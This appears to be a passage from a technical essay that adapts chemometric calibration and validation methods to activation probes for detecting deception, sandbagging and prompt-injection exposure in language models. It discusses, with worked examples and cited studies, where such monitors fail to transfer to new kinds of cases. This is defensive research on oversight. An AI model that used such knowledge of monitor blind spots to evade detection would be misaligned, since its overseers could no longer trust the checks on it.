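Chemists call the disturbances that spoil a calibration "matrix effects", where "matrix" means the rest of the sample, not an array of numbers. Kalivas and Spiers, in *Perspective on Chemometric Data Analysis Processes*, define a matrix effect as anything that alters the response of the pure substance being measured. The cause may be another substance, an interaction between molecules, sample preparation, or the instrument. In their view, these effects can combine in so many ways that every new sample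 could lie outside the calibration set.

They also point out that the choice among the many well-fitting weight vectors makes little difference if new samples come from the same distribution as the calibration samples. Under a matrix effect the choice matters, as in the eight-case example. For a language model, the matrix would correspond to topic, persona, formatting and everything else in the prompt that affects the activations.

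One remedy is to remove nuisance variation from the data before fitting the regression, commonly by external parameter orthogonalisation. Chemists can use it, for example, to make a calibration insensitive to temperature.

1. Measure a few samples at several temperatures.
2. Subtract each sample's spectrum at a reference temperature from its spectra at the others. The property has not changed, so the differences show only the effect of temperature.
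3. Find the leading principal components of the differences and put their directions in the columns of a matrix G.
4. Remove those directions from the calibration spectra,

$$X^{*} = X\,(I - GG^\top),$$

and fit PLS to the result. New spectra go through the same step before prediction.

The samples measured at several temperatures need no reference values, but they must differ only in the nuisance. In the eight-case example, comparing a deceptive medical answer with a deceptive legal one gives the difference (8, 0). Removing that direction leaves only the deception coordinate, and one PLS component then predicts every case correctly. Comparing a deceptive medical answer with an honest legal one gives (8, 2). Removing that direction reduces six of the eight cases to (0, 0), so the regression can no longer distinguish the deceptive medical answers from the honest legal ones.

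For activations, suitable pairs would be the same answer in two styles or on two topics, with its honesty unchanged. The method also assumes that the nuisance moves the activations in the same directions in the target cases. No published study appears to have tested external parameter orthogonalisation on language-model activations, but a few studies have tried related methods.

In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) predicted whether three models' answers to mathematics problems were correct, using activations the models computed while judging those answers. To keep the probe from relying on an answer's appearance, they recorded seven surface features, such as its length and number of digits. They then used least squares to predict the activations from these features and subtracted the predictions. The table shows AUROCs for classifiers fitted to GSM8K's school-level problems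 and tested on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Model | Original activations | Surface features subtracted | Surface features alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.808 | 0.567 | 0.801 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.763 | 0.624 | 0.772 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.595 | 0.448 | 0.771 |

Subtracting the surface features made the transfer much worse. In the opposite direction, from MATH to GSM8K, it cost at most 0.045. Gulati and Wunder offer a possible explanation. If B_S describes how surface features affect the activations in the calibration set and B_T how they do so in the target set, subtracting the calibration effect leaves

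$$X_T\,(B_T - B_S)$$

in the target activations, where X_T contains the surface features of the target cases. If length had no effect at all on the target activations, the subtraction would introduce one. Projection, as in external parameter orthogonalisation, can fail to remove a nuisance that has changed direction, but it cannot add a new one in this way.

In the last column, surface features alone predicted correctness on MATH about as well as the original activations did, or better, so subtracting them probably removed useful information too, which could also explain the result. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the models' numerical precision and the maximum answer length also differed between the two datasets. The probes were small neural networks, so a linear regression might have behaved differently.

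Negation is a more encouraging example. Earlier truth probes had failed to transfer from affirmative statements to negated ones. According to Ying and colleagues, Bürger and colleagues explained some of these failures in 2024 by finding that truth occupies two dimensions in the activations. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes a probe based on this idea, which separates truth from polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated). Here researchers knew that polarity was the nuisance and could easily produce examples of it, whereas it is less clear what to remove when a probe fails on sandbagging.

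Ying and colleagues removed truth directions from activations. Their methods could also be used to remove topic or style, but they did not test whether this improves transfer.

### Using target cases without labels

Developers often have many activations from the setting they care about but no labels for them. Domain-invariant PLS uses these unlabelled target cases to choose the components. Nikzad-Langerodi, Zellinger and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *Domain-Invariant Partial-Least-Squares Regression* because most existing methods for adapting a calibration dealt only with transfer between similar instruments. According to *Domain adaptation for regression under Beer–Lambert's law*, the components should be informative about the property in the calibration cases, and their scores should have a similar covariance in the calibration and target cases.

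The ordinary PLS weights w are proportional to X'y. *Moment-Based Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes a version of the algorithm that adds a penalty at this step, then regresses y on the resulting score and continues with the next component. The weights become

$$w = (y^\top y\, I + \gamma D)^{-1} X^\top y.$$

D measures the difference between the covariance matrices of the calibration and target activations, counting a decrease in variance as heavily as an increase. The penalty gives less weight to directions in which the two sets vary by very different amounts. The number γ sets the strength of the penalty, and γ = 0 gives ordinary PLS.

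If the topic coordinate in the toy example's target cases were 8 or −8 and unrelated to deception, D would be concentrated almost entirely in that coordinate. With γ = 5, the first component's weights would be about (0.11, 1.03), and every prediction would have the correct sign.

The method does not help with the original target set of honest medical and deceptive legal answers. In both sets, the topic has variance 16 and deception has variance 1; only the correlation between them changes. D is six times the identity matrix, so it penalises every direction equally, and the first component keeps its weights of (2, 1) however large γ is. Similar variances do not guarantee that a component relates to the property in the same way in both sets.

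The method has had some success in chemistry. Mishra and Nikzad-Langerodi compared it with ordinary PLS on near-infrared spectra of fresh fruit measured under changed conditions. The method raised R² by up to 67% and reduced the typical prediction error by 46%. They say its main limitation is that the property must have a similar distribution in both sets of cases.

That condition would be a serious problem for detecting deception. Half the responses in a calibration set might be deceptive, compared with perhaps one in a thousand in use. The difference between honest and deceptive responses contributes variance proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the deceptive share, so this variance would be about 250 times smaller in the target cases. The penalty could then suppress the direction that the regression is supposed to find.

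*Partial least squares regression with multiple domains* (2023) later extended the method to any number of datasets, with or without labels. *Transfer Learning for Tonal Noise Prediction in VRF Units* (2026) applies the method outside chemistry, to predict the noise of air-conditioning units under operating conditions that have no labelled measurements. There seems to be no published test of the method on language-model activations.

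Lin and colleagues propose a different use of unlabelled target cases, which is to reweight the calibration cases. Each calibration case gets a weight equal to the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{calibration}}(x)},$$

which is large for activations that are common among the target cases and rare in the calibration set. PLS then uses these weights throughout, including when it computes averages and chooses components. Weighting only the final regression would not be enough, since the components would still reflect the calibration set. In their simulations with 1,000 variables, ordinary PLS fell further behind the reweighted version as the shift grew, but that comparison supplied the true ratios. In practice the analyst has to estimate them, and Lin and colleagues report that the method still did better than the alternatives they tried on simulated and real data.

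In the eight-case example, the correct ratios would put all the weight on the honest medical answer and the deceptive legal one. One-component PLS would then have weights of (−0.235, 0.059) and predict the target cases perfectly. But it would do so mainly by treating legal answers as deceptive and medical ones as honest, and it would get the other six calibration cases wrong. Reweighting adapts a regression to one target set and may not improve its predictions on the next.

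Reweighting also depends on two conditions that activations may not meet. The rule linking activations to the property has to be the same in the calibration and target sets, and the calibration set has to contain some cases like each kind of target case. If a classifier can tell calibration activations from target activations without error, the ratio is zero for every calibration case, so reweighting leaves no usable cases and the analyst needs new labelled ones.

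## Which cases should the calibration set contain?

Reference values usually take more work to obtain than activations. A developer may have a hundred thousand recorded responses but only enough budget for experts to check three hundred. Chemists face the same problem when they have scanned a whole harvest but can afford laboratory analysis for only part of it.

The simplest option is to choose cases at random. A random sample has roughly the same mix of cases as the whole collection, but *A Training Set Sample Selection Method Based on SIMPLISMA for Robust Calibration* (2014) points out that it may miss the cases at the edges. The regression then has to extrapolate when applied to those cases.

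### Choosing cases by distance

Kennard and Stone (1969) proposed a method for choosing cases that cover the range of the measurements evenly in *Computer Aided Design of Experiments*. They meant it for planning experiments, but chemists now use it to select samples. The method requires only a distance between cases.

1. Take the two cases that are farthest apart.
2. For each remaining case, find the distance to the nearest case already chosen.
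3. Take the case for which this distance is largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are enough cases.

Suppose five cases have the values 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 on a single measurement, and there is money to label three. The method starts with 0 and 10. The other three are 1, 2 and 5 away from their nearest chosen case, so it takes the farthest, 5, next. Three cases drawn at random would, 70% of the time, include at least two from the cluster at 0, 1 and 2.

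However, Kennard-Stone selects the 10 first even if it is a recording error. *Selecting representative calibration samples* (Stevens and Ramirez-Lopez, 2026) therefore recommends screening for outliers beforehand. In a collection of language-model responses, the outliers might be empty replies or ones that repeat a word until they reach the length limit. The paper also describes an alternative, k-means sampling, which sorts the cases into clusters and takes the most central one from each. With three clusters, it would select 1, 5 and 10.

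Kennard-Stone ignores the reference values. If only the case at 2 is deceptive, the three chosen cases are all honest and no regression can learn anything from them. Galvão, Araujo and colleagues (2005), in *A method for calibration and validation subset partitioning*, addressed this with a method called SPXY, which follows the same steps with a different distance:

$$d(p,q) = \frac{d_x(p,q)}{\max d_x} + \frac{d_y(p,q)}{\max d_y}.$$

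Here d_x is the distance between two cases' measurements and d_y is the difference between their reference values. Dividing each by its maximum weights them equally. In the example, SPXY starts with 2 and 10 and then takes 0. With a yes/no property, the combined distance is at least 1 between cases with different labels and at most 1 between cases with the same label, so SPXY in effect runs Kennard-Stone within each class.

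SPXY needs every reference value in advance, so it can't reduce the cost of labelling. Galvão and colleagues designed it to divide samples that already had reference values into a calibration set and a validation set. They tested it with PLS on diesel spectra, using additional independent samples, and concluded that it may have an advantage over Kennard-Stone, random selection and full cross-validation. But a developer could run SPXY on provisional labels from another language model and pay experts to check only the selected cases.

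D-optimal design chooses cases to make the regression weights precise. For least squares, the variances and covariances of the weights are s²(X'X)⁻¹, where s² is the noise variance, and a D-optimal set maximises the determinant of X'X. For a straight line fitted to one measurement, this means maximising the sum of squared distances from the mean. The set 0, 1, 10 has a sum of 60.7 and the set 0, 5, 10 has 50, so D-optimal design would select the first. Putting the cases near the ends gives the most precise slope if the relation is straight, but leaves no case in the middle to show whether it is curved.

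Ferré and Rius (1996), in *Selection of the Best Calibration Sample Subset for Multivariate Regression*, applied a similar idea to PCR. They used only the spectra to choose which samples to send for chemical analysis, aiming to keep the variance of the regression coefficients low. For calcium in water and moisture in corn, this reduced the number of analysed samples by up to half, with a similar cross-validation error. With activations, the determinant is zero whenever there are more coordinates than cases, so the analyst would have to compute it from the scores on a few components.

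Local calibration chooses a separate set of cases for each prediction. In the method described by *resemble Memory-Based Learning in Spectral Chemometrics*, the documentation of a chemometrics package, the user finds the spectra in a labelled library that are most similar to the target spectrum, fits a regression such as PLS to those alone, and uses it to make the prediction. For a target at 1.2, for example, the three nearest cases are 0, 1 and 2.

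| Method | Three cases chosen | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Kennard-Stone | 0, 5, 10 | The extremes are genuine, and distance reflects differences that matter |
| k-means | 1, 5, 10 | A typical case can stand for its cluster |
| SPXY, with only 2 deceptive | 0, 2, 10 | Reference values are already available |
| D-optimal, straight line | 0, 1, 10 | The relation is linear |
| Local, target at 1.2 | 0, 1, 2 | Similar cases follow the same rule |

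Direct evidence that spread-out samples beat random ones is hard to interpret. *A Comparative Evaluation of Sample Selection Algorithms for Multivariate Calibration* (Sow, Sangaré and colleagues, 2026) compared four selection methods with random choice on the spectra of 58 batches of paracetamol tablets. Kennard-Stone gave a prediction error about a quarter lower than random choice. But each method was tested on the samples it had not selected, and Kennard-Stone tends to leave out the unexceptional ones, so its test samples may have been easier to predict.

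### Distance may mostly measure topic

The squared distance between two activations is the sum of their squared differences along the principal components. On average, each component contributes in proportion to its variance. In the four balanced cases from the earlier PCR example, topic accounts for 94% of the variance, so it also accounts for 94% of the average squared distance. A deceptive and an honest answer on the same topic are 2 apart, while two honest answers on different topics are 8 apart.

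Kennard-Stone could begin there with the deceptive medical answer and the honest legal one, the pair that could not separate topic from deception earlier. A third case would be enough to separate topic and deception in this small example, but real activations have many nuisance properties, and a method that selects the most different cases may use most of the labels to cover variation in those properties.

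Scaling the components only partly helps. The Mahalanobis distance, which chemists often use for selection, divides each component's contribution by its variance, so topic and deception would count equally, but so would components that contain only noise. When there are fewer cases than coordinates, using all the components generally makes every pair of cases the same distance apart. The analyst therefore has to keep only a few leading components, which may be the ones that reflect topic or response length.

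A distance dominated by topic could be useful for local calibration. The nearest neighbours of a medical answer would all be medical answers, so topic would hardly vary among them and could not distort the regression. In the eight-case example, fitting only the four medical cases gives the right rule, but only because one of them is honest. If every medical case in the library were deceptive, a local regression would classify all medical answers as deceptive.

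### How many cases of each kind?

A developer can instead sort cases into kinds and test whether examples of one kind help with another. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) did this for three properties: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. The main probe was a linear probe on Gemma-3-27B-IT that used a weighted average over tokens.

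Four other language models wrote the calibration conversations. Checkervarty fitted probes to between 10 and 590 of them and tested the probes on 14 evaluation sets totaling 6,462 conversations. Each evaluation set represents one kind of case. For high-stakes situations, these include medical records and chatbot conversations. For instruction-following, they include unjustified refusals and replies that answer the previous question instead of the current one.

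To compare how quickly the probes improved, Checkervarty fitted a curve to the AUROC at each number of cases n:

$$A(n) = L + \frac{U-L}{1+(n/m)^{-h}}.$$

The probe's AUROC starts near L and rises towards U, and h controls how steeply. The half-gain size m is the number of cases at which the AUROC is halfway from L to U. The median m was 22 for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and 164 for instruction-following.

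One possible explanation is that instruction-following is harder to detect. To test this, Checkervarty fitted probes to each kind of case alone, to all kinds together, and to all kinds but one, leaving out each in turn. The table gives medians. Transfer AUROC is the score of a probe fitted to one kind and tested on the others.

| | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, same kind only | 7 | 7 | 11 |
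| Half-gain size, all kinds together | 8 | 18 | 117 |
| Share of the gain from the other kinds alone | 95% | 90% | 67% |
| Transfer AUROC, generated cases | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Transfer AUROC, real cases | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

A probe needs about as few examples to learn a single kind of case for instruction-following as for the other two properties. But learning to recognise unjustified refusals teaches it little about answers to the wrong question, so each kind needs its own examples, whereas examples of nearly any kind will do for high-stakes situations. Checkervarty estimates that the lack of transfer between kinds in instruction-following accounts for 79% of the gap in half-gain size on generated cases and 66% on real ones.

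Reducing the calibration set from 590 cases to 80 lowered AUROC by at most 0.024 for the high-stakes probes and by 0.076 to 0.208 for the instruction probes. With 590 cases, the instruction probes' average AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.84 when the models that wrote the data were told which kinds of cases to include, rather than given only a general description of the property.

### A transfer test without target data

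A developer can run a version of this test before seeing any target cases.

1. List the K kinds of case that the property covers.
2. Write or generate labelled cases of each kind, both positive and negative.
3. Fit a probe to one kind, compute its AUROC on each of the others, and repeat for every kind.
4. Take the typical value T and compute

$$\hat{R} = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T).$$

R̂ estimates how many times more cases a mixed calibration set needs than a single-kind set. It is 1 if the kinds substitute perfectly for each other (T = 1), and K if a probe for one kind is no better than chance on the rest (T = 0.5). For the real instruction-following cases, K is 6 and T is 0.59, so R̂ is 5.1. The measured ratio was 4.7. The half-gain size for a mixed set is R̂ times the 7 to 17 cases that a single kind needed. A probe needs several times that many cases to get near its plateau.

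Al Zami and colleagues' six datasets of lies, where the average transfer was 0.732, would give an R̂ of about 3.7. This is only an illustration, because Checkervarty did not test the rule on lies, and the rule does not allow for transfers below chance, as a few of these were.

The estimates are rough. R̂ was within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of 14 evaluation sets with real cases, but for only 8 of 13 with generated ones. On generated instruction-following cases, R̂ was 3.0 when the measured median was 6.3, so a developer who relied on it would have collected too little data for the property that needed the most. The test can rank properties by how much data they need, but the evidence for this comes from only three properties, and within instruction-following, T did not indicate which kinds needed more.

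Generated cases also make transfer look better than it is, perhaps because they share patterns from the model that generated them. The high-stakes probes that scored 0.98 on other kinds of generated cases scored 0.80 on the corresponding evaluation sets. Fitting Checkervarty's probes also used some target data, since labelled cases from the same sources as the evaluation sets determined when fitting stopped. A more basic limit is that the test covers only the kinds of cases on the developer's list.

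Checkervarty found that the geometry of the activations was a poor guide, though inspecting it would take less work. Each kind has a line between its class averages, and the angles between these lines were about equally close to right angles for all three properties, even though transfer differed greatly. Checkervarty also tried 118 ways of predicting the half-gain size, most of them from the evaluation activations, and none predicted it better than knowing which property the probe was for.

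### Should the responses come from the monitored model?

Adding more generated cases does not help if they differ from real ones. Checkervarty's probes approached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 with real cases of the right kind, but levelled off at medians between 0.84 and 0.96 with generated cases. Calibration cases can be unrealistic, for example, because the monitored model would never have written them.

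To collect examples of deception, a developer can wait for the model to deceive of its own accord, instruct it to deceive, or insert a lie that somebody else wrote. Researchers call data off-policy when it does not come from the model's own normal behaviour. Kirch and colleagues studied such data in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2026). According to Checkervarty, they found that the effect of how responses are produced varies greatly between behaviours and is largest for those defined by the intent behind a response rather than its surface form.

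Deception is such a behaviour, which is a reason to distrust calibration sets made only of instructed or borrowed lies. When a model reads a borrowed lie, its activations may not resemble those it has when composing one. The model composes an instructed lie itself, but its activations may also encode the instruction, as several of the deception probes showed. Natural lies avoid both problems, but they are scarce, and someone has to establish that they are lies.

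Using text written by another model seems to matter less when the property is in the text itself. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, fitted linear probes to detect whether an AI agent had just read a web page, email or other tool result containing hidden malicious instructions. When they ran transcripts from other models through Qwen3-8B, its probe did about as well as the probes fitted to the models that had produced the transcripts. The malicious instruction is in the transcript whichever model reads it, unlike an intention to deceive, which belongs to the model that wrote the response.

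A calibration set of natural responses would still need variety. According to Checkervarty, Kirch and colleagues also concluded that closing the gap between domains may require much more diverse calibration data.

### What more labels buy

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, a study from Anthropic and the University of Washington, Wu and Wei (2026) measured the value of additional labels on a much larger scale. They fitted probes to 20 base models, using between 32 and a million labels. Their six datasets cover properties such as whether a statement is true and whether a request is harmful. All consist of minimal pairs, which are two texts that differ only in the part that decides the label. For example, one true statement names the branch of the US armed forces in which a man served, and its false twin names a different branch.

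With N as the model's size in billions of parameters and D as the number of labels, they describe the probe's error, 1 − AUROC, by

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}, \qquad E(N) = A N^{-\alpha}.$$

The error starts at 0.5 (chance) and falls towards a floor E(N) that more labels cannot lower. For true and false statements on Qwen2.5 models, A is 0.15, α is 0.22 and B is 3,400. The probe uses every layer and scores every token. The table shows the formula's AUROCs for two model sizes.

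| Labels | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

These figures are approximate, because the formula typically misses the measurements by 0.03, and by 0.115 at worst. But larger models clearly need fewer labels. When fitted separately, the smallest Qwen2.5 model needed 8,200 labels to get halfway to its floor, and the largest needed 240. On this task, the floor may fall with size partly because larger models have learned more facts, since a probe can hardly detect that a statement is false if the model hasn't learned whether it is true.

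These numbers are far larger than Checkervarty's 22 cases. The properties and models differ, but the minimal pairs probably explain part of the gap. Wu and Wei found that on many public safety datasets the label can be predicted from the words alone, so a probe trained on 32 labels performs nearly as well as it can. If a few dozen cases produce an excellent probe, the developer should check whether it is detecting an easier cue instead of the intended property.

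With few labels, a simple probe can be the better choice. On the 32-billion-parameter model, an ordinary linear probe on the last token did better than the larger probe up to about 9,100 labels, and worse beyond that. Wu and Wei did not test PLS, which might also do well in the lower range.

The test cases came from the same six recipes as the calibration cases, so the formula gives only the benefit of adding more labels of the same kind. The error floor for an unfamiliar kind of lie could be much higher. In the eight-case example, adding a million copies of the same eight cases would not change the one-component regression's error.

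### When only the easy cases have reliable labels

Developers may most want a probe for answers that nobody can check, such as a long proof or a complicated security review. They could calibrate on easy cases and hope that the probe also works on hard ones (easy-to-hard generalisation). Or they could use unsupervised elicitation, which means searching the activations from unlabelled hard cases for a direction that has the properties truth should have.

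Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested both approaches on Llama 3.1 models. They calibrated a linear easy-to-hard probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to mathematics solutions, political claims and sequences of computer commands, some of which were malicious. One unsupervised method takes the activations for each question once with "yes" appended and once with "no", subtracts one from the other, and uses the first principal component of the differences.

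One of three problems with the unlabelled data was that other features stood out more than truth. When the researchers added features unrelated to correctness (punctuation, tense or flattery) to mathematics solutions, the most prominent ones made the results worse. On a set of political statements, most methods separated left from right instead of true from false, even though the prompt asked about truth. An unsupervised PCA probe is open to the same objection as PCR.

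The second problem was that malicious commands are rare, so a realistic unlabelled set may contain hardly any. This imbalance often made the unsupervised methods worse. On the command sequences, though, they did poorly even when half were malicious, partly because of features like answer length. The imbalance did not affect the easy-to-hard probe, which does not use the unlabelled set.

The third problem was questions without a factual answer. When Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics with political value judgments, the methods were often at least as confident about the value judgments as about the mathematics. Fitting a probe to both the easy labels and the unlabelled hard cases sometimes helped, but no method did reliably well on all three problems. Some of the datasets were artificial, as the researchers acknowledge, and mathematics and politics were unusually easy to separate by subject.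 Despite these limitations, their warning holds that a probe's errors will go unnoticed where nobody can check the answers.

A probe calibrated on easy questions may also learn to predict human approval instead of truth, because the true answer to an easy question is usually the one a person would believe. Adding more easy questions will not fix this. The developer needs cases where the answer that seems obvious to an untrained person is wrong and an expert can verify the right one, such as a question about a common medical misconception, or code that looks correct but fails a test. These cases show whether the probe predicts what is true or what people would believe.

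### A design that crosses the property with its nuisances

In a crossed design, the property occurs equally often with every value of each nuisance property. Dong and colleagues used a similar design for their data, combining four sets of agent instructions, four collections of tasks and six forms of attack. Four of the 96 combinations were impossible, which left 92. Within a combination, some of the agent's steps followed a malicious tool result and others did not, so recognising the combination was not enough to predict the label.

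They calibrated on eight combinations and tested on 16 in which the instructions, tasks and attacks were all new. Across eight models, the best layer's AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979, though they chose that layer using the same test cases. For one model, GLM-5.2, calibrating on a single combination gave an AUROC of 0.944, and calibrating on all eight gave 0.949. The added variety helped little, as with Checkervarty's high-stakes situations. The evidence on lies suggests that a calibration set for deception would need more variety.

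For a probe that detects false answers, the calibration set should contain both true and false answers for each value of the nuisance variables, including the instruction, whether the answer obeys it, how plausible the answer is, and its topic. A developer can start by writing a true and a false answer to each question and placing each answer after two prompts, one asking for the truth and one asking for a falsehood.

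| Prompt asks for | Answer | Obeys the prompt | Reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | True | Yes | 0 |
| Truth | False | No | 1 |
| Falsehood | True | No | 0 |
| Falsehood | False | Yes | 1 |

Each prompt comes before half of the false answers, and half of the false answers are obedient, so a probe that detected only the instruction or only obedience would score 0.5 on these cases. A developer who wants to detect the intention to deceive can use the same four cases with the first column as the reference value, but the activations would have to come from responses for which the intention is real.

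The obvious answer should be right for half of the questions and wrong for the other half. This also balances plausibility, because the false answer is then the plausible one in half of the questions. With two topics, there are 16 combinations of prompt, answer, question type and topic. Forty questions for each topic and question type would give 160 questions, and pairing each question with every combination of prompt and answer would give 640 cases. The four cases from one question are not independent, so the effective sample size is closer to 160 than to 640.

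With this balance, the first PLS component gives no weight to nuisances that only add to the activations, as in the four balanced cases. If a nuisance interacts with the property, so that falsehood changes the activations differently in medicine than in law, the component averages over the two topics. The developer can check for this by fitting a probe on one topic and testing it on the other, and can then add cases where the probe transfers poorly.

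The number of combinations doubles with every yes/no nuisance that can vary independently. One property and five such nuisances make 64 combinations, but 16 are enough to balance every pair. The developer can choose eight of the 32 nuisance combinations so that every pair of nuisances is balanced, and use each of the eight with both labels. No combination of these nuisances can then predict the label. Obedience and plausibility are exceptions because they depend on the answer. For instance, the prompt and obedience together always reveal whether the answer is true. A kernel regression or a neural-network probe could learn that combination, so a linear regression is safer here.

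The developer can match features with many values, such as length, instead of crossing them, for example by keeping the two answers to a question within a few words of each other. Before computing any activations, the developer can try to predict the reference values with a linear regression on the listed nuisances alone. Its AUROC on held-out questions should be close to 0.5.

The origin of the text also needs balancing. A model rarely gives a deliberately false answer when asked for the truth, so the developer will have to insert some. If only the false answers were inserted, a probe could detect the insertion instead of the deception. It is safer to insert all four answers and to add the model's own responses as a separate kind, with honest and deceptive examples of both kinds. Kennard-Stone is more useful at this stage, because it can pick varied questions from the candidates within one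 topic and question type without upsetting the balance.

Every question comes with both true and false answers, so no feature of the question can predict the label, even one the developer never thought of. Features of the answers can still predict it. If the false answers are always slightly vaguer than the true ones, the calibration set contains no vague true answers or precise false ones, and the developer can add them only after noticing the pattern.

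## How should the validation set be built when future cases will differ?

If the validation set is a random fifth of the labelled cases, it contains every kind of case in about the same proportions as the calibration set. The estimated error therefore applies only to new cases of the same kinds, and gives no information about kinds of lie that the developer didn't collect.

Westad and Marini (2015), in *Validation of chemometric models*, fitted PLS to near-infrared spectra of oat flour from the 2006 and 2007 harvests. Random cross-validation within those two years selected seven components and gave a typical error of 0.40, but the error on the 2008 harvest was 0.78. Cross-validation across years, fitting to one harvest and predicting the other, selected five components and gave an error of about 0.6. The five-component regression's error on the 2008 harvest was also about 0.6, so splitting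 by year gave a more accurate error estimate and a better regression.

Near-duplicates make a random split even more misleading. Suppose a developer writes 100 scenarios, samples ten responses to each, and puts a random fifth of the 1,000 responses in the validation set and the rest in the calibration set. Nearly every validation response will share its scenario with a calibration response, because the chance that the other nine responses to its scenario all land in the validation set is about one in two million. If the responses to each scenario are all deceptive or all honest, a probe that only detects which scenario a response came from will get nearly every validation case right.

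The validation set should hold out whole units of whatever will be new in use. *How (and why) to create a good validation set* (2017) describes a competition to identify the species of fish caught by boats. The organisers tested entries on boats absent from the training data, so competitors also needed to validate on boats they had not trained on. For oats, the unit is a harvest or a variety. For deception, it is usually a scenario family, or a whole model if the probe has to work on several.

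### Splitting by distance

Chemists often use Kennard-Stone or SPXY to pick widely spread cases for the calibration set, then validate on the rest. In *On Splitting Training and Validation Set*, Xu and Goodacre (2018) tested how well this estimates error. They simulated cases with ten variables and three classes, at three degrees of class overlap. Because they generated the data, they knew the highest accuracy any classifier could be expected to reach: 97.5%, 90% and 65.6%. They drew sets of 30, 100 and 1,000 cases, split them in many ways, and fitted PLS and another linear classifier. They then compared the accuracy on each validation set with the accuracy on 1,000 fresh cases.

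Kennard-Stone and SPXY gave the least reliable estimates. The estimates were generally too low when only 10 to 20% of the cases went into calibration, and too high when more than half did. On the two harder problems, several of these splits gave a validation accuracy of 100%. Xu and Goodacre attribute this to the methods putting the most representative cases in the calibration set, which leaves an unrepresentative validation set. Westad and Marini's plots show the same problem in real spectra. When they split a collection of pharmaceutical tablets by Kennard-Stone, the validation set contained no tablets from one of the collection's two clusters.

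Xu and Goodacre still chose mostly reasonable settings with these poor validation sets. A validation set that overestimates every setting's performance about equally still ranks the settings correctly. The exceptions came when several settings tied at 100%. With 1,000 cases, the choice of splitting method hardly mattered.

The Duplex method avoids the imbalance by sending widely spread cases to both sets. With the values 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, it puts 0 and 10 in the calibration set, then puts the most distant remaining pair, 1 and 5, in the validation set. But this makes the two sets alike, and a developer needs them to differ when the target cases will differ. Xu and Goodacre's fresh cases also came from the same distribution as the others, so their study did not test a shift. Kennard-Stone is better reserved for choosing which calibration cases to label.

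### Rotating the families

Leave-one-group-out validation is cross-validation in which each held-out part is one whole group. If the analyst uses it to pick the setting with the best result, that result overestimates performance on new groups, because the setting came first partly by luck. Nested validation avoids this by choosing the setting without one group, then testing it on that group.

Suppose the labelled cases fall into six families: instructed lies, role-play, insider trading, flattery, false denials of knowledge, and sandbagging. The developer has to choose among 60 settings, which are the combinations of four layers, five PLS component counts, and three penalties for the logistic regression that turns PLS scores into probabilities.

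1. Put the sandbagging cases away and leave them alone until step 5.
2. Take one setting, fit it to four of the remaining families, and compute its AUROC on the fifth. Repeat until each of the five has been left out once.
3. Average the five AUROCs. Do the same for the other 59 settings, which brings the total to 300 fits.
4. Choose the setting with the highest average and refit it to all five families.
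5. Apply the result to the sandbagging cases once. This AUROC is the final estimate.

Testing on sandbagging alone gives only one estimate, and that family may be unusually easy or hard to predict. The developer can repeat all five steps, holding out each of the other families in turn, to get six estimates in total. Each round may choose different settings, so the estimates measure how well the procedure works, not how well any single probe does. To build the probe for actual use, the developer runs the selection once more on all six families and refits.

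Averaging the scores in step 3 is a choice, and it can favor a setting that does poorly on one family. A setting that scores 0.95 on four families and 0.40 on the fifth averages 0.84, which beats a setting that scores 0.82 on all five. The second may well be safer if nobody knows what the next kind of lie will look like.

Westad and Marini recommend a similar scheme for measuring organic carbon in soil from ten sites. The analyst chooses the number of components by cross-validating across seven of the sites, then predicts organic carbon at the other three. They add that ten sites are not guaranteed to cover the variation among all other sites. Similarly, six families of lies are not guaranteed to cover the variation among all other families.

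### When target labels guide a choice

Suppose all 60 settings are worthless, with a true AUROC of 0.5, and the developer scores them on 50 lies and 50 honest answers. Each AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.06. If the settings' errors were independent, the best of the 60 would score about 0.63 by luck. Real settings tend to make similar errors, which reduces this inflation but does not remove it.

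Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) guarded against this in *Legible Failures*, where they probed 16 models for word pairings stated in the prompt. They fitted each probe to a third of the trials, chose its layer on another third, and computed the results on the last. The chosen layer changed between repeated runs on 10 of the 16 models, so the choice depended a good deal on chance.

Testing on fresh target cases removes the effect of a lucky choice, but the result is still biased if target labels guided that choice. A layer that suits sandbagging will also do better on new sandbagging cases, but a developer without sandbagging labels couldn't have found it. Yoo and Skapars therefore call the result of their component search an upper bound on transfer, even though they tested it on held-back target cases.

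Target labels can also influence a probe indirectly, through the choice of layer. Yoo and Skapars used layer 15 because Ying and colleagues had found that it transferred best between datasets. Ying and colleagues' tests included insider trading and sandbagging, so labels from the target sets may have helped even the baseline probe. Canavan and colleagues tested probes that need no labels, but they took activations from the layer where one such probe did best on ordinary mathematics problems. Finding that layer presumably required knowing which solutions were correct.

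### Choosing settings without target labels

Machine-learning researchers call the wider problem domain generalisation, which means predicting in domains that were absent from the calibration set. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) distinguishes three ways to choose settings. The analyst can validate on cases held back from every calibration domain, on one left-out domain at a time, or on labelled cases from the target domain (the oracle method).

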